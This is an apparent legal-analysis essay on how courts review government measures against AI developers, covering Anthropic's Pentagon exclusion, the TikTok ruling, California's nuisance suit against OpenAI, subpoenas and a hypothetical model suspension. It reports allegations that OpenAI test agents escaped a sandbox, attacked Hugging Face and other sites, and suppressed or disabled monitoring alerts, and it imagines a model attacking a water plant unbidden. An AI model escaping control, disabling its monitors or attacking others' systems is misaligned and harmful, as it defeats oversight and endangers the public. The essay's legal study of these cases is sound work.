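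Frazier criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility.

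Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Notice & Comment likewise contrasts the rarely used 2018 act with the ordinary procurement channels through which the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic.

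The government told Lin that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with subcontractors' use of Claude. She noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this and that existing rules appeared to cover risky subcontractors.

### Was it retaliation for speech?

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for what it says, even if they could have taken the same action for another reason. An extract from Katsas's opinion in Reason gives the three things a company must prove:

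1. The First Amendment protects what it said.
2. Officials took action that seriously harmed it.
3. They did so because of what it said.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the exclusion was harmful enough to support a retaliation claim, but he found no causal connection between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It excluded Claude only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

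Anthropic relied on Hegseth's post of 27 February, in which he denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology." Katsas thought the post was mainly about the contract. In it, Hegseth also called the company's behavior a case study in how not "to do business" with the Pentagon and demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

Lin had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier. She pointed to Michael's memorandum, which said the risk rose as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the label after the dispute became public and announced it the day after Amodei's public statement.

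The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei refused the contract term and publicly criticized the Pentagon in the same statement, on 26 February. The memorandum is better evidence for Anthropic, since a company's comments to the press are weak evidence of whether it will tamper with its software. The Pentagon's best evidence is that it had tolerated similar advocacy for years.

When the evidence is this mixed, the burden of proof can decide the case. Under the Ninth Circuit precedents that Lin followed, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, and Lin held that it had not proved this. Katsas did not reach that step because he thought Anthropic had failed to connect its speech to the exclusion at all.

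Lin was also judging a wider set of actions. A disagreement about weapons and surveillance can explain why the Pentagon dropped a supplier, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should stop buying software from Anthropic. The last two measures look more like punishment, and they were not before the D.C. Circuit.

Henderson did not address retaliation, because she thought the exclusion unlawful under the statute. A future developer would have a stronger retaliation claim if officials excluded it for criticizing them even though it was still willing to accept their terms.

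### When notice can wait

Anthropic also claimed that the Pentagon violated due process by acting before the company had a chance to respond. To make such a claim, a company must first show that the government took away a liberty or property interest.

Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the company must show both damage to its reputation and the loss of a legal right or status. Lin found both, because the government had labeled Anthropic a threat to national security and had taken away its right to compete for federal work.

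The next step is to decide what procedure the government owed. Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which George Eldridge objected that the government had ended his disability benefits without a hearing. A judge weighs three things:

1. how much the affected person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much better safeguards would help;
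3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge because it thought that medical records usually gave officials a reliable basis for a decision, that he could respond in writing beforehand, and that a later hearing could restore any benefits he should have received.

National security strengthens the government's case, but a company can still win. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farm projects it had bought in Oregon near a naval training site. Ralls had presented information about the deal to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, but the government had not told the company what evidence it was relying on.

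The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Ralls was entitled to notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but the government could keep classified evidence secret. Henderson, who would later dissent in Anthropic's case, wrote the opinion. The court ruled only on procedure and did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous.

*Ralls* shows why the second part of the *Mathews* test matters, since a company cannot correct a mistake if it does not know what officials believe. Lin thought Anthropic's case was a clear example. Michael feared that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and its engineers could have explained that the company had no access to the installed model. The government later dropped the interference theory. It could also have shared its evidence safely, since it eventually filed the entire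 record in public.

Officials may act first in a real emergency, as with the dangerous coal mines in *Hodel*. If they warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank accounts, for example, the group could move the money. Lin found that the Pentagon had no comparable reason to hurry. It had given itself six months to stop using Claude and was still negotiating a contract.

The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon's need to move quickly justified giving notice afterward. The military could argue that the six-month period does not disprove urgency, because it needed time to replace Claude safely but could immediately stop contractors from building the model into more systems. That argument is plausible for new projects, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not have sent Anthropic the memorandum on 2 March and asked for a reply within two days.

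The 2018 act has its own notice requirement, which the Pentagon said it could postpone because the matter was urgent. Katsas held that any mistake in postponing notice was harmless. Anthropic had received the formal determination on 19 March, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). The company then responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge," it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

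This reasoning is open to criticism. Hegseth had ended his post of 27 February with "This decision is final." An official who has publicly committed to a decision may be less willing to change his mind than one who has not yet decided, which is the main reason to hold a hearing before deciding. If a failed request for reconsideration always makes the lack of notice harmless, agencies have little reason to give advance notice.

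The ruling is also in tension with one that the D.C. Circuit had issued five weeks earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a technology company, on a list of Chinese military companies. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and the unclassified evidence before listing it, because the government had shown no particular need for speed. It also refused to presume that an earlier response from Hesai would have made no difference. The two decisions are easiest to reconcile if excluding Claude was urgent, but Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about whether it was.

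Although Hesai won, the court left the company on the list while the matter went back to the Pentagon. A developer that wins only because it lacked proper notice may therefore get a hearing but still lose its business while it waits.

These cases suggest how a court might review an emergency order to shut down a model. If a federal agency, acting under a valid statute, found that a model was helping people attack hospital computers and ordered its developer to take it offline that night, a court would probably excuse the lack of advance notice. The agency should then promptly give the developer its unclassified test results and consider a written response. If the agency instead allowed six months for the shutdown, it would have trouble explaining why it could not hear from the developer first.

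### Buying a model and banning it

The D.C. Circuit upheld a decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors could use in military systems. The government has more freedom to choose suppliers than to regulate private business, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick another AI company.

A government buyer must still respect the First Amendment. In a 1996 case, Keen Umbehr, who hauled trash for a Kansas county, said that officials had ended his contract because he criticized them. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must weigh a contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interests as a customer. The Court took this test from *Pickering*, a 1968 case about a teacher who criticized a school board.

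Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply to Anthropic because the government had gone beyond its role as a customer. Hegseth had told contractors not to deal with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. At oral argument, the government's lawyer conceded that the more lenient *Pickering* test covers only decisions about the government's own contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would win under that test too, because the measures went far beyond any security risk the Pentagon had identified.

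The government can do a company great damage just by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from defense-related customers. More than a hundred business customers raised concerns with the company, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a hospital or bank that does no work for the Pentagon can keep using Claude. To forbid that use, the government would have to act as a regulator under a different law.

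## Orders to stop: TikTok and California's suit against OpenAI

In 2024 Congress, acting as a regulator rather than a customer, ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app's American business or face a ban. In November 2026 California asked a state court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

### What Congress ordered

More than 170 million Americans used TikTok, an app for sharing short videos. Its parent company, ByteDance, owned the algorithm that chose each user's videos, and Chinese law required ByteDance to assist China's intelligence services. American officials spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance but decided that its proposal did not remove the danger.

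Congress then passed a law that left Americans free to watch TikTok but barred companies from distributing, maintaining or updating it in the United States. The ban would take effect on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the American business first. A sale counted only if the president found that it ended Chinese control and any cooperation over the algorithm or users' data.

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued. They argued that nobody could complete such a sale in the 270 days Congress had allowed, so the law amounted to a ban, and the government did not dispute this. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January and upheld the law a week later in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). President Trump then postponed enforcement several times while negotiations over a sale continued.

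### Why the law survived

The justices first asked whether the First Amendment applied. The law regulated who could control a company, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of speech. But closing the app would clearly affect what its users could say and see. In an unsigned opinion, the Court acknowledged that it had no clear framework for deciding when a rule about something other than speech burdens speakers so heavily that it requires First Amendment review. It assumed without deciding that this law required such review. Justice Sotomayor would have decided the question, because she thought precedent left no doubt that the First Amendment applied.

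The justices applied intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on what TikTok's videos said. TikTok could not have escaped the law by showing different videos, and the government's main reason for it, keeping Americans' personal data away from China, had nothing to do with their content. Lawmakers who name one speaker in a law often have an unstated dislike of what that speaker says, but the justices thought TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control explained why Congress had singled it out.

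The Court upheld the law because of the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. If a user gave TikTok access to a phone's contact list, the app could collect names, photos and notes about people who had never used it. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand this data because it had better ways to spy, but the Court deferred to Congress's prediction about the risk. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as warnings to users or limits on sharing data, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the mildest measure that would work. The justices also stressed that the ban was conditional, because a sale would end it.

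The government had also argued that China might secretly change what Americans saw. This was much closer to a concern about content and might have led to strict scrutiny. The justices avoided the question by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad they had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He doubted that the law was content-neutral, but thought it served a compelling interest and that officials had spent years looking for alternatives.

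The Court emphasized the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. The ruling would most help a government restrict a chatbot controlled from China. But the law's general provisions cover apps on which users share content with one another, so they might not cover a chatbot that people use alone.

An order against an American developer would not involve a foreign adversary, whose role in the TikTok case made the justices so deferential. The government could still use the distinction between its two reasons for the TikTok law, by comparing the fear that a model will break into computers to the worry about data, and the fear that its answers will mislead voters to the worry about manipulated videos.

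### Closing a bookshop

An older case shows when an order to stop needs no First Amendment review. In the 1980s a deputy sheriff went undercover in an adult bookshop in Kenmore, New York, and reported that customers were having sex and prostitutes were soliciting there. The district attorney, Richard Arcara, asked a court to close the shop for a year under a law against using buildings for prostitution. New York's highest court applied the *O'Brien* test and ruled for the shop, because an order against the illegal acts would have been enough.

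The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). Chief Justice Burger reasoned that burning a draft card can express an opinion but that prostitution expresses nothing the First Amendment protects. The law also applied to every kind of building. Selling books did not entitle the owners to a special test, and they could sell the same books somewhere else.

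Justice O'Connor agreed but warned that the case would be different if officials had used the nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop whose books they disliked. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the state should have tried arrests or a narrower order before closing a bookshop for a year. The owners eventually won when the case returned to New York, where the state's highest court held that the closure violated the state constitution's guarantee of free expression. A developer facing a state order could therefore also look to the state's constitution for protection.

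In the TikTok case, the justices quoted *Arcara* to explain that an order about conduct needs First Amendment review if the conduct is itself partly expressive or if the rule falls disproportionately on people engaged in speech. A city's order to close a data center for breaking the fire code meets neither condition, even if the data center runs a popular chatbot.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

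On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. The suit concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out days later from Hugging Face.

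According to the state's account in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions. The state also says that in May and June agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

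OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but the state's complaint alleges that it deliberately leaves them off models it is training and experimenting with. The California Department of Justice says the company knew these models were dangerous but still tested them in a setup with security flaws and too little supervision.

California makes two legal claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misleadingly told customers and the public that it monitored its tests closely and ran them in secure isolation. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer bears the risk of OpenAI's experiments.

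The state is asking the court to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, return money it obtained improperly and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

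OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The remark about being singled out could become a legal defense if OpenAI found evidence that Bonta chose the company because of something it had said. Without such evidence the argument is weak, since a prosecutor may start with the company that had the best-known accident. Four days before Bonta sued, several advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition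 Law* (2026) alleges, for example, that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

Bonta also chose to sue in state court, where judges are not bound by Ninth Circuit rulings such as *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* In most of the disputes over AI disclosure laws, a developer sued an official in federal court, but here OpenAI will have to raise the Constitution as a defense before a state judge. OpenAI could not easily ask a federal judge to step in, because the Supreme Court held in *Huffman v. Pursue* (1975), which involved a state's nuisance case against an Ohio cinema, that federal courts should generally not interfere in such cases.

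### Why unsafe testing is easier to regulate than outputs

When an escaped agent sends commands to another company's servers, no person reads them as a message. Like the trading signals in *Vartuli*, they are probably not speech. California could bring the same nuisance claim against a factory that leaked chemicals. On these facts, a judge could follow *Arcara* and decide that an order to test models safely needs no First Amendment review.

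OpenAI's best reply would be that testing is a necessary step toward speech. The company publishes research based on its tests, and it cannot responsibly release a chatbot without them. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although these are not speech either. But that tax applied only to publications, and in practice to a few large newspapers, whereas California's Unfair Competition Law covers every business in the state. The reply would be stronger against an order that stopped OpenAI from training any language models, or against a new statute that applied only to companies that make them.

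California's deception claim does concern speech. As with SB 53's rule against false statements, the state has a stronger case over marketing than over opinions in essays or interviews. An example of such marketing would be if OpenAI advertised constant monitoring that did not exist.

At least eight other states had sued over what ChatGPT writes before California did, Boone reported. They allege, among other things, that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages users to harm themselves. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 and also claims a public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

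An order to stop a model's output still raises a First Amendment problem when the state calls that output a nuisance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a judge's order shutting down a newspaper was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The newspaper had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, and the judge had closed it under a state law that treated scandalous newspapers as nuisances. The newspaper won because Minnesota had closed it for what it printed, unlike the Kenmore shop, which lost because of what people did there.

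A private case in San Francisco involved orders of both kinds. A woman alleged that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing about three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order restricted one person's access to a service after alleged misconduct. She had also asked the court to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy and from writing psychological diagnoses of identifiable people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Such an order would restrict what ChatGPT may say to all users, and OpenAI would have a serious First Amendment objection.

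### How far an injunction may reach

Even if California proves its case, a judge cannot order whatever would make OpenAI safer. An injunction has to prevent future harm, and OpenAI will say that it has already fixed its testing environment. The state can respond by citing OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

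The order also has to be clear. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" data security program, because the laboratory could not tell what would satisfy it. An order to use "adequate safeguards" in AI testing would have the same defect. California would do better to ask for specific measures, such as disconnecting the most capable hacking models from the internet.

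An injunction that restricts speech may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant interest, which is a closer fit than a statute needs. The Supreme Court set this test in *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), reasoning that a judge's order against one party carries a greater risk of censorship than a general law. The case concerned protests at a Florida abortion clinic. The Court upheld a 36-foot buffer zone around the clinic's entrances and driveway, but struck down a rule against approaching patients within 300 feet of the clinic and a ban on signs with images that patients could see.

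California's courts have allowed broad nuisance orders within such limits. In 1997 the state's supreme court let San Jose prohibit alleged gang members from appearing together in public in one neighborhood, although doing so is normally lawful. A judge could similarly stop OpenAI from running tests that would be legal for a company with a better safety record.

The table applies these rules to some terms California might request. No judge has considered any of them, so the assessments are inferences.

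| Possible term | Strength of OpenAI's speech claim |
|---|---|
| Keep test models that can attack computers off the internet | Weak, because the term concerns conduct |
| Have a person watch the riskiest tests and able to stop them | Weak, for the same reason |
| Stop misdescribing test safeguards to customers | Weak if the order is limited to statements the state has proved misleading |
| Report each loss of control to the state in confidence | Fairly weak if the report contains facts about what happened |
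| Publish the causes of each incident and what OpenAI learned | Moderate, because the company would have to give its judgment in public |
| Stop training any model that can find software flaws | Moderate, because the order would also prevent lawful research and answers |
| Make ChatGPT refuse all questions about hacking | Strong, because the order would depend on content |

In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to take some new step, such as rebuilding a testing system, but not an order to stop doing something. The state therefore has a reason to phrase its requests as prohibitions.

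The case may well end in a settlement. A company can consent to more than a judge could impose after a trial, so OpenAI might agree to publish incident reports even if it could have fought an order to do so on First Amendment grounds. The settlement would bind OpenAI but would not show that a state could force the same terms on another developer.

### Subpoenas and inspections

Bonta's office sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026, after opening an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly also stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers around that time.

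The state says OpenAI stonewalled. The complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), says the company provided "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta wants details of every incident OpenAI knows about. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep doing so.

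The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, gives a company little protection against a subpoena for its records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order against price fixing. The producers objected that the commission was fishing for evidence. Justice Jackson answered that agencies may check that companies are obeying the law, even out of "official curiosity." An agency can demand records without probable cause to suspect wrongdoing, as long as it has authority for its inquiry and the demand is reasonably related to that inquiry and not too indefinite. California's supreme court adopted essentially the same test for the state attorney general in 1961.

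A demand for the logs of every test in which an agent escaped would easily survive a court challenge. OpenAI would have a stronger objection to a demand for every message its employees had ever written about safety. It could also ask a judge to keep trade secrets and security details confidential, but a corporation cannot refuse to comply on the ground that its records might incriminate it.

A company that refuses to comply with an investigative subpoena is entitled to have a judge consider its objections before it faces punishment. California officials can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company risks contempt if it then disobeys the court. OpenAI's partial answer was therefore not necessarily unlawful. Now that California has sued, the state can also demand documents through the exchange of evidence before trial.

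*Morton Salt* does not protect a subpoena that officials issue to punish speech. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from a media watchdog, which he had targeted after it published critical reporting about the social media platform X. Bonta's subpoena followed a cyberattack, so OpenAI would find it hard to claim that the subpoena was meant to punish speech.

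On-the-spot inspections face tighter limits. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the register 5–4 because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before complying. Justice Sotomayor thought that allowing this review would place little burden on the police. They could issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, and the owner could ask a judge or hearing officer to cancel it. If the police feared that the owner would alter the register, they could guard it until the judge or hearing officer ruled.

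Closely regulated industries are an exception, but Sotomayor noted that the Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI is unlikely to qualify, since the first state safety law for it took effect in 2026. A statute that let inspectors enter a developer's offices and read its test logs on demand would probably be invalid. The statute would probably be constitutional if it instead required the developer to preserve the logs immediately and gave the developer a few days to object before handing them over. Inspectors can act without waiting in an emergency, for instance to shut off AI agents that are attacking a hospital.

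### A 30-day suspension

The limits on orders to stop are easier to see when different officials try to impose the same order. Suppose a trucking company uses a popular American model to plan its routes. Acting as an agent, the model breaks into the control system of a city's water plant and shuts off the pumps for six hours. Nobody told it to do this, and its developer can't explain why it did. Officials want the model offline for 30 days while investigators look for the cause. No court has decided a case like this, so what follows is inferred from rulings on other subjects.

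Two objections would be fairly weak whoever issued the order. The developer could call the suspension a taking of its property, but in 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat even a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. The developer could also claim that the order suppresses speech, since millions of people write and learn with the model. A court might follow *Arcara* and find no First Amendment issue, or assume there is one and apply intermediate scrutiny, as in the TikTok case. The government could probably pass that test because its reason is the attack on the water plant. It would have a much harder case if it had acted because the model told someone how to poison the water, since the order would then depend on what the model said.

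The developer would have a better argument about scope in every version. The model caused the damage while running as an agent with access to other computers. If the developer can switch off that access and leave the chatbot running, officials need evidence that doing so would not be safe enough.

#### By a state court

A state attorney general could ask for the suspension under nuisance and unfair competition law, which Bonta has used to seek changes to OpenAI's testing. Objections based on legal authority and due process would be weak if the judge heard both sides. Once the state shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, California judges presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant, although the defendant can rebut this.

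The developer's objection would be strongest if the order took the model offline in all 50 states, because the Constitution limits one state's power over the national market. The judge could limit the order to users in the state, but that would not protect the water plant if the trucking company was outside it. The developer's other good objection would rest on *Madsen*, under which the state would have to justify every function it shut down if a court found that the order burdened speech.

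The state should bring the logs that connect the model to the attack and sworn statements from engineers on whether the fault could recur. It should also explain why disabling the agent functions would not be enough. The developer should have a chance to answer with its own experts. A judge who thought another attack was hours away could act without hearing from the developer, but California law would then require a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. An order issued this way therefore could not by itself cover the full 30 days. The judge should set a date, perhaps two weeks in, to ask what the investigators have learned.

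#### By the president alone

The president's order would be the easiest to challenge, because no statute clearly lets a president take an American model away from American users. The developer would rely on *Youngstown* and ask a court to stop officials from enforcing the order. Emergency economic powers would not help the president much, because they address foreign threats. Federal courts blocked the 2020 attempt to ban TikTok under those powers even though the app's owner was Chinese.

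Better evidence would not give the president the missing authority. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though his officials had sworn that a steel shortage would endanger soldiers in Korea. A hearing would not supply the authority either, though acting without one would also give the developer a due process claim. The speech claim would add little unless the president had recently attacked the developer for its model's political answers, in which case officials' statements would be important evidence of retaliation.

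The president would still have lawful options. Federal agencies could stop using the model for a month, and the president could ask the developer, without threats, to withdraw it. The Justice Department could also ask a federal court for an order. Its best precedent would be *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against leaders of a railroad strike although no statute specifically authorized it. The Court compared the obstruction of the railroads to a public nuisance. Judges today might be reluctant to extend such an old and much-criticized decision to software, but the government would have to present its evidence to a court before the model went offline.

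#### By an agency under a new federal statute

Suppose Congress passed a law that let an agency suspend a frontier model for up to 30 days if the model had caused serious damage to essential services and seemed likely to do so again. Objections to the agency's authority would be weak, as long as the incident fit the statute's definition. The state court's main problem would also disappear, because Congress can regulate a national market.

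The developer would have a stronger free-speech argument than the Kenmore bookshop had, because this statute would apply only to companies that make AI models. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The TikTok ruling would help the agency if the suspension was conditional, so the statute should let the developer restore the model as soon as it had fixed the fault. The statute should also define a serious incident by the damage done, because a definition that included "harmful information" would invite strict scrutiny.

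Due process would be the developer's best objection, because a 30-day suspension can end before anyone reviews it. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave it a reliable reason to act. But it also held that the state violated due process by not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterward, since he could have served the whole suspension before he could contest it.

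An agency may sometimes take longer to decide if someone independent has already examined the evidence. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank president, partly because a grand jury had already charged him with a crime. The AI agency would have only its own assessment of the incident. Congress should therefore require a hearing within about five days, before an official who had not ordered the suspension, and a decision within ten.

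At that hearing, the agency should present the logs, its own test results and its reasons for rejecting a narrower order. It should give the developer all unclassified material, as *Ralls* requires, and avoid relying on secret evidence. In the TikTok case, the justices decided the case without the classified material the government had filed, and Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns."

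The agency might still not understand the fault after 30 days. If it could renew the order automatically, a short emergency measure would turn into a ban that no one had justified. The statute should require the agency to make new findings and hold another hearing before each extension, and should let the developer appeal to a court each time.
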